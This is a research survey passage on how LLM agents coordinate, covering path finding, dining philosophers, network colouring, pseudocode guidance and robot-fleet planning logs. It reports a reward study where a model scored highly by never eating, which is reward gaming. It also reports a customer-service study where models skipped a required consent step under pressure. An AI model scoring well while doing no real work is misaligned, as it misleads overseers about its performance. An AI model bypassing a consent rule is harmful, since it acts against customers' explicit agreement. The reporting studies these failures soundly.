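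For other tasks, serializability in the database is not enough. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that relies on stock levels, a supplier's certificate, spending rules and a manager's approval. If the issuer revokes the certificate while the agent is preparing an order, the database can still process the order without violating serializability, because the certificate is stored elsewhere. The paper proposes *cognitive serializability*, which requires everything the agent relied on to remain valid until the order takes effect. Guaranteeing this takes a complete record of the agent's inputs and the cooperation of outside parties, such as the certificate's issuer. He and Yu's prototype prevented every error they introduced in 28 test scenarios and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each transaction.

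## Experiments on models coordinating without a coordinator

Many fleets have no program that can refuse or delay their agents' actions. The agents have to avoid conflicts themselves, by judging the situation and sometimes by exchanging messages. No theorem predicts how often this works, so researchers measure it, usually on problems that classical algorithms can solve.

### Path finding

Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2024), in *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose every robot's move at each time step. An ordinary program checked the moves and reported any collisions without suggesting a remedy, so the model had more help than a fleet without a coordinator would have. A run failed if the plan was more than three times as long as the optimal one, or if the model failed five times in a row to correct a step. These are the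 success rates:

| Map | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, 8 × 8 cells | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Rooms, 32 × 32 cells | 100% | 80% | 20% | – |
| Maze, 32 × 32 cells | 0% | – | – | – |

Each percentage comes from only five scenarios, so even 100% is compatible with a true success rate of 57%. When the model had to write the whole plan at once, it solved at most 10% of instances with two robots and none with four or more.

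Because the checker caught collisions, almost all the failures came from a lack of progress. In 77% of them, robots went back and forth in one area of the map, and nearly all the rest involved long detours. The model also missed simple opportunities to wait. In one instance with two crossing routes, a one-step wait would have given the optimal makespan of 5, but the model moved a robot aside and needed 6 steps.

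The same researchers, Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, later developed this test into a benchmark in *Solving Multi-Agent Path Finding as an LLM Benchmark* (2025). They again report that models succeed with a single robot and on the empty map but fail on the room and maze maps.

A newer open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better in *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026), which tested it with nine robots on two 16 × 16 grids. A program scored every proposal and accepted only improvements. When one agent controlled all nine robots, 39 of 40 runs ended with every robot at its goal and no collisions. On the first map, the plans were on average about 8% worse than optimal, and finding one took about ten minutes.

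The researchers then divided the robots among three agents. When the program reported collisions to the agents and showed them the routes of the other robots involved, all 40 runs ended safely. When agents received no information about one another's robots, only 2 of 20 did. In all ten runs without this information on the first map, the nine robots reached their goals, but one to five collisions remained, always between robots of different agents. In six of those runs, each agent had found shortest routes for its own robots with no collisions among them, so no agent had reason to change its plan.

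Even the informed agents relied on the program. About a third of the proposals that brought an agent's own three robots safely to their goals would have caused a collision with another agent's robot.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MASTraceBench*, tested whether discussion among agents helps. They gave the model Qwen3-32B 157 path-finding instances and asked for a complete plan for each. With a single agent, an average of 69.7% of the robots reached their goals. A debate among three agents raised this to 77.3% but used about five times as many tokens, and the best method reached 78.7% with 8.5 times as many. These figures count robots rather than solved instances, so a plan that strands one of three robots still scores 66.7%.

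### Dining philosophers

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) studied deadlock without a coordinator. In its version of the dining-philosophers problem, five copies of the same model sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. In each of up to 30 time steps, all five simultaneously choose whether to take the left fork, take the right fork, release their forks or wait. If two reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. A philosopher with two forks eats at the end of the step and puts them back.

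If all five philosophers take their left fork in the first step, nobody can eat. Copies of one model with the same prompt are likely to make the same choice, so they have to find a way to act differently. The benchmark records a deadlock when the philosophers hold all the forks but none has two, even though one could still release a fork. It also records a deadlock if time runs out before everyone has eaten a set number of meals.

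| Player | Episodes | Deadlocks, acting simultaneously | 95% interval | Meals per step, acting simultaneously | Deadlocks, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25.0% | 11.2–46.9% | 0.446 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55.0% | 34.2–74.2% | 0.455 | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70.0% | 48.1–85.5% | 0.437 | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 59.1–88.2% | 0.271 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% | 0.146 | 0% |
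| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% | 5.3–29.7% | 0.303 | 0% |

Every model deadlocked more often than random players, who seldom all reach in the same direction, although the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. But GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 ate more than the random players, so the deadlock rate alone understates how well they did.

Taking turns eliminated deadlock for three of the five models. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of episodes, but mainly because its philosophers made too little progress before time ran out, not because they were stuck in a circle. In those episodes, about 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini in the same setting.

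Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks:

| Condition, with simultaneous actions | Episodes | Deadlocks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 90.0% | 74.4–96.5% |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% | 70.3–94.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% |
| Five rounds of messages | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% |
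| Prompt that omits the goal | 20 | 100% | 83.9–100% |
| Prompt to predict the neighbours' actions | 20 | 5.0% | 0.9–23.6% |
| Prompt with a timing rule | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% |
| Prompt with a grab-order rule | 20 | 0% | 0–16.1% |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90.0% | 69.9–97.2% |
| Ten philosophers | 30 | 10.0% | 3.5–25.6% |

In a single round, all the philosophers send their messages at once, so they can all announce the same plan. Further rounds let them respond to each other and agree on who goes first. Even then, their actions matched their stated intentions only 76.2% of the time. If each philosopher independently followed its announcement at that rate, all five would do so in about 26% of steps. None of the 20 episodes deadlocked, but a proof that assumed agents carry out their announcements would not apply here.

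Under the grab-order rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left fork first. Some neighbours therefore want the same fork first. One gets it and the other waits with no fork, so the five can never hold one fork each. Like the lock-order theorem, this argument rules out a circular wait as long as everyone obeys the rule. All 20 episodes produced exactly 22 meals, which suggests that Gemini applied the rule the same way every time.

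The timing rule is for philosophers to sometimes wait a turn or two before taking a fork. This makes deadlock less likely but can't rule it out, because they might all wait equally long and then reach for their forks at the same time. Philosophers ate 0.275 meals per step with this rule, compared with 0.146 with the unchanged prompt and 0.733 with the grab-order rule.

The large drop with ten philosophers is harder to explain. A circle then requires all ten to hold one fork each, but this alone probably doesn't account for the drop. If five philosophers acting independently all fell into the pattern 90% of the time, ten would do so 81% of the time. The prompt states the number of philosophers, so Gemini may have behaved differently when told there were ten.

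Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines whether agents coordinate, not the model's capability. That conclusion is too strong, because the first table shows that five models under the same protocol had deadlock rates from 25% to 90%. It is also too strong because the researchers tested the three-round discussions and the prompt rules only with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Why zero in 20 is not a proof

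If n independent episodes produce no deadlocks, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

For 20 episodes, this is 16.1%. A model that deadlocked in 5% of episodes would have a 36% chance of completing all 20 without a deadlock. In the test with five rounds of messages, a single deadlock in 20 episodes raised the observed rate from 0% to 5%.

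Bringing the upper limit on the deadlock rate below 0.1% would take more than 3,800 episodes without a deadlock. That result would apply only to the tested model, prompt and table, so a new version of the model would need new tests. A coordinator that enforces the grab order prevents circular waiting in every episode, regardless of which model proposes the actions.

The proof shows that agents cannot end up waiting on each other in a circle if they all obey the grab-order rule. The experiment with that rule in the prompt measures whether Gemini obeys it. The twenty episodes contain thousands of decisions, but many repeat the same situations, so they reveal little about how the model would behave in an unfamiliar one.

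### High scores without meals

A philosopher who never picks up a fork can't cause a deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, found that a common type of score can reward this. In their second study, from June 2026, the philosophers took turns in random order for five rounds. The researchers ran 630 episodes, 30 for each of seven models or model versions at tables of 5, 10 and 15, and calculated a reward for each:

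reward = 1.0 × (1 if no deadlock, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × meals per turn − 0.3 × variance in meals − 0.1 × share of actions spent thinking.

The "think" action does nothing except pass the turn. These are the results for six of the models with five philosophers:

| Model | Mean reward | Deadlocks | Meals per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10.0% | 1.9 |
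| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 16.7% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53.3% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.128 | 86.7% | 0.5 |

Mistral-Small scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 although its philosophers never ate. With 10 and 15 philosophers, it had the highest reward of any model, at 0.994 and 0.992. Eating could lower the score. Claude Opus 4.7 received an average bonus of 0.053 for meals but lost 0.063 because they were unequally distributed.

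In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B received a perfect reward of 1.0 because the software could not read any of its actions, so nothing happened. Tests of coordination should therefore report completed work separately from avoided conflicts.

### Colouring, matching and agreement

Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, tested agents that can talk only to their neighbours in a network. The agents exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, and then each gives an answer. The prompt states the goal but no algorithm. There are five tasks:

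- **Colouring:** Each agent joins a group that none of its neighbours has joined. The number of groups is one more than the largest number of neighbours that any agent has.
- **Matching:** Agents form pairs with neighbours until no two unpaired neighbours remain.
- **Leader election:** Exactly one agent declares itself the leader.
- **Consensus:** All agents choose the same value, 0 or 1.
- **Vertex cover:** Agents select a set that includes at least one end of every link and has no unnecessary members.

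The main test used 27 networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. A run counted as solved only if the answers of the whole group were correct. The table gives the percentages solved by six of the ten models:

| Model | Colouring | Matching | Leader election | Consensus | Vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62 | 75 | 89 | 99 | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 | 55 | 96 | 100 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 | 55 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
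| o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 92 | 92 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | 36 | 69 | 85 | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14 | 18 | 19 | 69 | 8 |

Consensus is the only task in which copies of a model benefit from having the same default answer, since they succeed if they all give it. In colouring, neighbours have to choose different colours.

Colouring always has a solution, because there are more groups than any agent has neighbours. If agents choose one after another, each can pick a group that none of its neighbours has taken. In a connected network of four agents, four rounds of messages are enough for every agent to learn the entire network. The agents could then all work out the same colouring, for example by assigning groups to agents in alphabetical order, and succeed every time. Yet even with four agents, no model did consistently well on all five tasks.

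Grötschla and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents, and its success rate fell steadily to almost zero as the networks grew. Some decline is inevitable when a single mistake counts as failure. If each agent independently had a 1% chance of error, 85% of networks of 16 would succeed, but only 37% of networks of 100. The same effect appears in the main test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro put 96% of neighbouring pairs in different groups but solved only 62% of colouring runs.

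The transcripts show some of the causes. Agents often agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed one without telling their neighbours. They also relied on outdated information. In one matching run, two neighbours told each other early on that they were pursuing other partners. Both ended up without partners because those attempts failed and they never contacted each other again. In a vertex-cover run, one agent wrongly described the shape of the network in the final round, and two of the other three believed it even though earlier messages had contradicted it.

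### Results that newer models may have overtaken

The 2024 path-finding results are probably out of date. GPT-OSS-120B handled nine robots reliably, whereas GPT-4 Turbo solved only 20% of the room scenarios with eight. However, Ilin and Richtárik's grids had a quarter as many cells as the room map and only a few small walls. A direct comparison would require testing a current model on Chen and colleagues' room and maze maps, with the same checker and limits but many more scenarios. Better reasoning would probably help the uninformed teams less, because an agent can't deduce where another agent's robot will go.

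We can't tell from the two dining-philosophers studies whether newer models deadlock less often, because the studies used different turn-taking rules, time limits and prompts, and the second had no random players for comparison. Researchers would need to run the newer models in the simultaneous version of DPBench, and to test the message rounds and prompt rules on models other than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

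Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *AgentWorld* (2026) tested four main models on long collaborative tasks and found success rates of 0–50% on coordination tasks and 50–100% on survival tasks. More communication did not ensure success. GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages, about 44 per task, but ranked third, with an overall success rate of 36%.

*CypherMAS* (2026) suggests that some models can now handle larger networks. GLM-5.2 passed messages through networks of 25 agents almost perfectly, while most models with fewer than 27 billion parameters failed. Both models in the gpt-oss family also failed almost every time. They could not send several messages in one step, so an agent that received several requests handled one and dropped the rest, which left other agents waiting. GPT-OSS-120B's success with robot routes therefore did not carry over to this task, which has a different interface.

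Passing on messages is also different from deciding which of two neighbours should give way. Researchers could run GLM-5.2 and other recent models on the AgentsNet colouring and matching tasks with 16 and 100 agents to find out whether performance still declines as the network grows.

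## Experiments with the algorithm given as text or run as code

Language models that coordinate without help have to devise a procedure and carry it out. If researchers put an algorithm with a proven guarantee in the prompt, the models only have to carry it out. The guarantee still assumes that every agent executes the algorithm exactly, so its usefulness depends on how closely the models follow written instructions.

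### From no guidance to complete pseudocode

Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, tested this with the message-passing software that Grötschla and colleagues built for AgentsNet. They generated 15 networks of 16 agents, five of each of three types:

- small-world networks, with mostly local links and a few shortcuts
- scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many of the links
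- Delaunay networks, flat meshes that link nearby points

Agents exchanged messages for 2D + 1 rounds, where D is the largest number of links separating any two agents. The tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The first three tasks were colouring, matching and vertex cover, as in AgentsNet. Agents can solve all three by a simple local method. For colouring, it works as follows:

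1. Each agent without a group proposes one that no neighbour has taken, and sends the proposal to its neighbours.
2. If two neighbours propose the same group, a tie-breaking rule decides between them.
3. An agent that loses no tie commits to its group and tells its neighbours, which remove that group from their options.

An agent always has a group left to choose, because there are more groups than it has neighbours. Two neighbours never commit to the same group, since one of them would have lost the tie or already removed that group. The number of rounds needed is usually proportional to the logarithm of the number of agents.

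Rachmut and colleagues varied how much of the algorithm the agents received:

| Guidance | What the agents receive |
|---|---|
| None | The task and the rules for messages |
| Function description | What each helper function should do, in words |
| Function pseudocode | Pseudocode for the helper functions, without the main procedure that uses them |
| Main pseudocode | The main procedure, without the code of the helper functions |
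| Full pseudocode | The complete algorithm |
| Code | No model takes part, and a Python program runs the algorithm |

For example, one helper function proposes a group. In the description, the agent chooses at random among its remaining options or, if it has none, takes the group least common among its neighbours. In the pseudocode, the same rule is an explicit if–else statement.

The researchers counted the errors in each result, squared the count, added one and took the natural logarithm. In colouring, an error is a link between two agents in the same group. A network with no errors scores 0, and networks with one, two and three errors score 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30. These are Gemini's mean scores, with standard errors:

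| Guidance | Colouring | Maximal matching | Minimal vertex cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 ± 0.43 | 1.03 ± 0.34 | 2.74 ± 0.44 |
| Function description | 0.55 ± 0.26 | 0.78 ± 0.31 | 2.21 ± 0.34 |
| Function pseudocode | 0.34 ± 0.12 | 0.80 ± 0.30 | 3.03 ± 0.40 |
| Main pseudocode | 1.05 ± 0.33 | 1.85 ± 0.46 | 2.34 ± 0.38 |
| Full pseudocode | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 2.61 ± 0.49 | 3.48 ± 0.25 |

The code solved every instance of all three tasks, so its score would be 0 on each. Agents with the full pseudocode had the same algorithm and number of rounds but made errors on every task. Those errors must come from how the model carried out the instructions.

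Guidance clearly helped with colouring. Any network with a clash scores at least 0.69, so the mean of 0.34 with function pseudocode implies that more than half of those runs had no clash. On matching, the full algorithm made results worse by about 2.7 standard errors, a difference too large to attribute easily to chance. The small gains from function descriptions on matching and vertex cover could be chance.

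With Gemini, main pseudocode did worse than no guidance on matching, and function pseudocode did worse than no guidance on vertex cover. These results contradict Rachmut and colleagues' conclusion that partial pseudocode consistently beats no guidance. Llama and Qwen add little support for that conclusion. Every form of guidance helped Llama, but Qwen performed about the same with or without it, and both generally made more errors than Gemini.

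### Why models depart from the instructions

Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the grab-order rule in the dining-philosophers test with no deadlocks. That rule only specifies which fork a philosopher takes first. The colouring algorithm requires an agent to remember its neighbours' commitments, compare proposals and update its options over several rounds, so the agent has many more chances to make a mistake.

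Such slips become more likely as a task gets longer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight repetitive tasks, using about 200,000 prompts. In one task, the models had to list moves for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The prompt stated exactly which disk to move at each step, but accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. The researchers explain this by small random errors that build up until one of them changes the output. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters: r, a rate of noise, and q, the number of plausible ways to go wrong. When q = 2, it simplifies to

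accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is such that a model is right 99% of the time at length 10, it is right 68% of the time at length 20 and 25% at length 40.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the complete plan for a long task and found that they made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were still in the context. Larger models carried out many more steps but still showed this effect. Letting models reason before answering reduced it.

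None of this explains why full pseudocode can be worse than no guidance. Agents without a procedure may keep negotiating and repair clashes as they notice them, while agents that follow one imperfectly may commit early and move on. *AlgoPilot* (2026) reports a related problem on reasoning and programming tasks, where unnecessary guidance sometimes led a model to make errors that it would have avoided by solving the problem directly. Rachmut and colleagues suggest that too much detail constrains the model's reasoning, but their experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

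The wording of an algorithm also affects a model's accuracy. When Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply numbers by treating them as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, it was more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Rachmut and colleagues might therefore have got different scores if they had worded their pseudocode differently, though the Python program's result would have been the same.

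### Truncated search and lost optimality

Rachmut and colleagues also set three harder tasks, in which the agents had to find the best solution for the whole network: the colouring with the fewest clashes using only three groups, the largest possible matching and the smallest vertex cover. They tried guidance from two algorithms. One was the local method, which finds valid solutions but not necessarily the best ones. The other was *distributed depth-first search*, in which agents choose values one after another and backtrack until they have ruled out anything better. Gemini's mean scores were as follows, with the same measure of error:

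| Guidance | Three groups, local method | Three groups, search | Largest matching, local method | Largest matching, search | Smallest cover, local method | Smallest cover, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.35 | 2.35 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Function description | 1.92 | 3.15 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 2.35 | 4.23 |
| Function pseudocode | 1.56 | 2.02 | 1.01 | 1.96 | 3.29 | 2.77 |
| Main pseudocode | 2.49 | 3.47 | 1.37 | 1.72 | 2.83 | 3.97 |
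| Full pseudocode | 1.89 | 2.38 | 1.85 | 2.37 | 3.68 | 1.54 |

No level of guidance was best throughout. The full search algorithm gave the lowest error on vertex cover and the highest on matching.

Some Gemini teams beat the Python program that ran the search. The theorem guarantees an optimal answer only if the search runs to the end, and the researchers stopped the program after the same 2D + 1 rounds as the models. In a network with D = 3, that is seven rounds. If passing the search from one agent to the next takes a round, 16 agents need 15 rounds to choose their first values, before any backtracking, so the program would have had to answer when its search had barely begun.

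The limit on rounds rules out this algorithm's guarantee, but the agents could still find an optimal solution. If they pass on everything they learn, D rounds are enough for each to learn the whole network and run the same exhaustive search on its own. With 16 agents, that means checking 65,536 possible vertex covers or about 43 million colourings with three groups, which is easy for an ordinary program.

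The models outperformed the truncated search, which is a reason to choose an algorithm that fits the deadline. The local method does, and when run as code it had the lowest error of any kind of agent on these harder tasks, although it guarantees only a valid solution.

### Four ways to combine a model with a solver

A model can also take over only part of a solver's work. Mahmud, Benhamou Goldfajn and Zilberstein (2025), in *Distributed Multi-Agent Coordination Using Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, extend distributed constraint optimization to problems that people describe in words and pictures. Someone might tell an agent which colours they prefer and which neighbours it should avoid matching, without giving any numerical costs. The paper defines four types of agent:

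| Type | What the model does | What the ordinary program does | What remains of the solver's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0, classical | Nothing | Runs the solver | All of it |
| A1, instruction-following | Interprets the instructions and chooses each new value | Runs the rounds and sends the messages | Nothing that depends on choosing the best value |
| A2, conversational | Negotiates the costs with other agents | Solves the resulting problem | All of it, for the negotiated costs |
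| A3, algorithm-simulating | Decides every step of the algorithm | Carries out the model's commands | Nothing |

The last column follows from what each proof assumes. *Maximum Gain Message*, for example, never makes a solution worse, because each agent correctly calculates how much a change would improve it. An A1 agent's model may estimate that gain incorrectly. Two A1 agents may also disagree about costs. Suppose they should choose different colours, but one prefers A and the other prefers B. If they must clash, the first would rather both chose A and the second would rather both chose B, so the pair has no single cost function to which a theorem could apply.

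A2 agents remove this disagreement before the solver starts. They exchange proposed cost tables for a fixed number of rounds, and if the tables still differ, the agents apply a rule such as taking the average. With DPOP as the solver, the result would be optimal for the agreed table, even if that table didn't reflect what people wanted.

Mahmud and colleagues used a simpler solver, the *Distributed Stochastic Algorithm* (DSA). In each round, an agent usually switches to the value that costs least given its neighbours' current values, and occasionally picks one at random. DSA does not guarantee an optimal solution, so these experiments measure how well models replace its steps and can't show the loss of an optimality guarantee. The main tests used ten problems, each with ten agents, 23 links and four possible values per variable. On the colouring task in words, DSA with hand-written costs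 averaged 74.9 and random choices averaged 161.1. The models' average costs over the second half of each run were:

| Model | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.1 | 111.5 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100.5 | 97.4 | 103.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.3 | 103.3 | 159.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 117.8 | 160.2 | 159.2 |

A2 had a higher average cost than A1 with three of the four models, even though more of the proof applies to it. The solver was sound, but the models often gave it poor cost tables. A2 does let agents that share a cost table calculate the total cost and keep the best assignment they have found. The assignments that GPT-4o's A2 teams kept had an average cost of 74.2, lower than the average for any A1 team.

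Only GPT-4o-mini could imitate DSA closely. It made every decision correctly for the first ten rounds, but only about 65% after that. Its A3 cost was still close to its A1 cost, probably because DSA, unlike DPOP, already makes random moves and can recover from a bad one.

On a meeting-scheduling task, GPT-4o-mini scored 40.1 as A1 and 41.1 as A3, both better than DSA's 48.1 (lower is better). A model can therefore beat a solver that comes with no guarantee on the quality of its answer.

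Mahmud and colleagues also trained ModernBERT, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters, on 8,000 of DSA's decisions for each type of agent. On random networks of 50 agents, the trained teams had average costs of about 420, compared with 422.5 for DSA and 512.6 for GPT-4o-mini as A1. But their performance fell sharply when prompts differed in length or structure from the training examples, so matching DSA's average on familiar prompts doesn't guarantee similar performance on others.

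### Ranked goals and a fixed rule

A fixed rule can guarantee part of the result while models make the judgements. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models*, Ismayilov, Wen and colleagues (2025) had two to six agents divide an equal number of goals among themselves on 100 random grids of 20 × 20 cells. Each agent's model ranked all the goals. If two agents' rankings conflicted over a goal, the lower-numbered agent got it.

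This rule gives every agent a different goal, whatever the rankings. Agent 1 gets its first choice, agent 2 gets its favourite among the rest, and so on. Since there are as many goals as agents, nobody is left without one. The quality of the assignment depends entirely on the models:

| Method | Average makespan |
|---|---|
| Best possible assignment | 13.93 |
| GPT-4.1, ranking at every step, with a table of distances | 15.12 |
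| GPT-4.1, ranking once, with the table | 15.50 |
| GPT-4.1, ranking at every step, without the table | 17.67 |
| Each agent in turn takes the nearest free goal | 17.93 |
| Random assignment | 20.54 |
| LLaVA, ranking at every step | 27.98 |

With distances in the prompt, GPT-4.1's teams came within 9% of the optimum when they ranked the goals at every step and within 12% when they ranked them once. Without distances, they did barely better than agents that simply took the nearest free goal. LLaVA, an older model that processes images and text, did worse than random assignment, partly because it kept switching goals. The rule ensures that no two agents have the same goal at any step, but agents can still switch goals before they arrive. Ranking the goals only once prevents this switching but slightly increases travel time.

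The rule doesn't prevent collisions either. Each agent follows its own shortest path, and the simulation lets agents swap places, which can't happen in a collision-free plan.

A program could also have assigned the goals. Six agents can be matched to six goals in only 720 ways, and the researchers found the optimum by checking them all. A model's ranking would be more useful where the right goal depends on more than distance.

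### Flexibility and code

The best argument for using language models is that real problems seldom arrive fully formalized. Mahmud and colleagues suggest that an A3 agent could continue when a message is lost, or adapt when someone changes a constraint partway through. But they tested neither case, and classical researchers have already designed solvers for some such cases.

The evidence for flexibility is stronger in systems that use it only for the parts of a task without a formal description. In *Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation*, Mendoza, Tuck and colleagues (2026) simulated rescue robots in a city with spreading fires and moving people. A language model determined which tasks were needed and how many robots should patrol. An optimization program assigned ground robots to those tasks, and a standard search algorithm directed the patrols.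 The system rescued 98% of civilians, compared with 89% for the best alternative, and used a sixth of the tokens.

Free conversation can also succeed, though less efficiently. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents cooperating in the game Minecraft. In one version, a model proposed a division of work in a compact formal language, and fixed rules checked that the two halves fitted together. In the other, the agents talked to each other instead. With the same DeepSeek model, both versions completed nearly all tasks, but the conversations used 2.8 times as many output tokens.

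When a rule can be stated exactly, the evidence favours enforcing it in code. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tested customer-service agents that had to get a customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking, while simulated customers pressed them to skip this step. With the rule in the prompt, GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50 tasks and the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 in 29 of 128 runs. When a program withheld the tools until the customer had agreed, neither model broke the rule, and the task completion rate did not change significantly.

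Most of the coordination results above come from small or older models, and a current model would probably follow the colouring algorithm more closely. But newer models still struggle with long exact calculations in text. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 part of a logical formula and 32 examples, and asked for the next term. When the models had to account for 127 earlier terms, each found the right next term in 3 of 100 attempts. When they could write and run code, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 50 of 50 attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 49 of 50.

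A follow-up test with two smaller Qwen3 models checked whether having a program helps a model that can't run it. After a model had solved one step with code, execution was switched off but the working program stayed in its context. Accuracy on the next step was below 1%. The formula task is much longer than colouring a network of 16 agents, though, and with only 15 earlier terms Sol was right in all ten attempts without code. Running current models on Rachmut and colleagues' networks, with and without a tool that executes the pseudocode, would show whether the same gap exists in coordination.

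Agents that each write their own code can still fail to coordinate. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, asked models to write programs for small cooperative games and then paired programs written independently. In one game, the first player sees a cat or a dog and can signal which it is with a light. Some programs assumed that cat comes before dog and "on" before "off", so "on" meant cat. Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant cat. Each program worked with a partner that used the same convention but failed with one that used the opposite. The programs often ignored a safe option that needed no convention and earned half the maximum reward. A coordination theorem covers agents that all run compatible parts of one algorithm, so a fleet has to share the proved program to get the guarantee.

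## Records of robot and software fleets

Most controlled experiments start from a precisely stated problem, and a program checks the result against the rules. A working fleet starts from a person's request and ends with a report that the job is done. The request or the report can be wrong even if the coordinator works perfectly.

The logs of Tuzov and colleagues' twenty simulated robots are useful because they follow commands from request to report. Between the model that writes the plan and the planner that finds the routes, a program checks the plan and sometimes corrects it. The result has to be right in four separate ways:

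| Property | Meaning | What checks it in this system |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | The plan contains only permitted actions, with the right fields | A program that reads every part of the plan |
| Correct meaning | The assignments and goals match the command | Rules for a few known mistakes |
| Feasible motion | The robots can travel the planned routes | The path planner |
| True completion | The robots did what the operator asked | A program that samples their positions five times a second |

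A plan that passes one of these checks can still fail the others.

### Plans in the right format

Tuzov and colleagues first tested the plans without running any robots. Each model answered 44 commands five times, which gives 220 responses. A program checked the structure of each plan and some of the command's requirements. For some tests, the researchers also supplied a *response schema*, which asks the model for output in a specified format. These are the percentages of responses that passed:

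| Model | Without a schema | With a schema |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B, local | 70.0 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B, local | 71.4 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, local | 75.0 | 75.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, local | 78.6 | – |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, local | 87.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, hosted | 90.5 | 51.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, hosted | 89.5 | 80.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, hosted | 91.4 | 88.6 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B, hosted | 93.2 | 95.0 |

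The schema had no consistent effect. It helped the smallest model, but Qwen 3.5-9B did far worse with it, both on the researchers' own computer and on a hosted service. The study does not identify the cause.

Without a schema, the local models produced 259 failed responses. In 115 of them, the plan had an invalid structure or the program could not read the output. Another 82 had errors in formation details, and 34 failed checks on the robots' goals. A coordinator that runs the same checks can reject all of these plans before any robot moves.

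The program would still let some wrong plans through. In one test case, the command gives coordinates for certain robots, but the program checks only that the plan names the right robots and gives them the right number of different goals, so a plan that sent every robot to the wrong place could pass.

### Plans with the wrong meaning

In three of the 13 main simulation runs that used a language model, a saved plan sends an extra robot to a pickup. Each assignment is valid by itself, so a program can detect the mistake only by comparing the two and applying the requirement that one load needs one carrier. Tuzov and colleagues added a rule for this. If two robots are assigned to the same pickup and only one continues to the drop-off, the rule removes the other. It corrected the plan in two further runs. The first three runs completed all their tasks despite the extra robots.

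A related problem occurred when two loads had the same destination and the plan sent both carriers to the same point. This case has no solution in the standard formal model of path finding, because each robot must stay on its goal. Another rule now moves the two goals apart. In one run, it placed them 0.75 metres on either side of the original point, still within the drop-off zone. Two recorded runs without the rule completed eight of nine tasks, and three runs with it completed all nine. The software version and the route to the hosted model also changed between these runs, so the rule may not explain the improvement.

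Formations were harder to check. When first asked for a column, the model correctly placed three followers 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres behind the leader. When asked again in the same session, it confused a column with a line, and the robots took up the wrong positions. A program could have caught this by checking that every follower was directly behind the leader, but only if someone had already defined "column".

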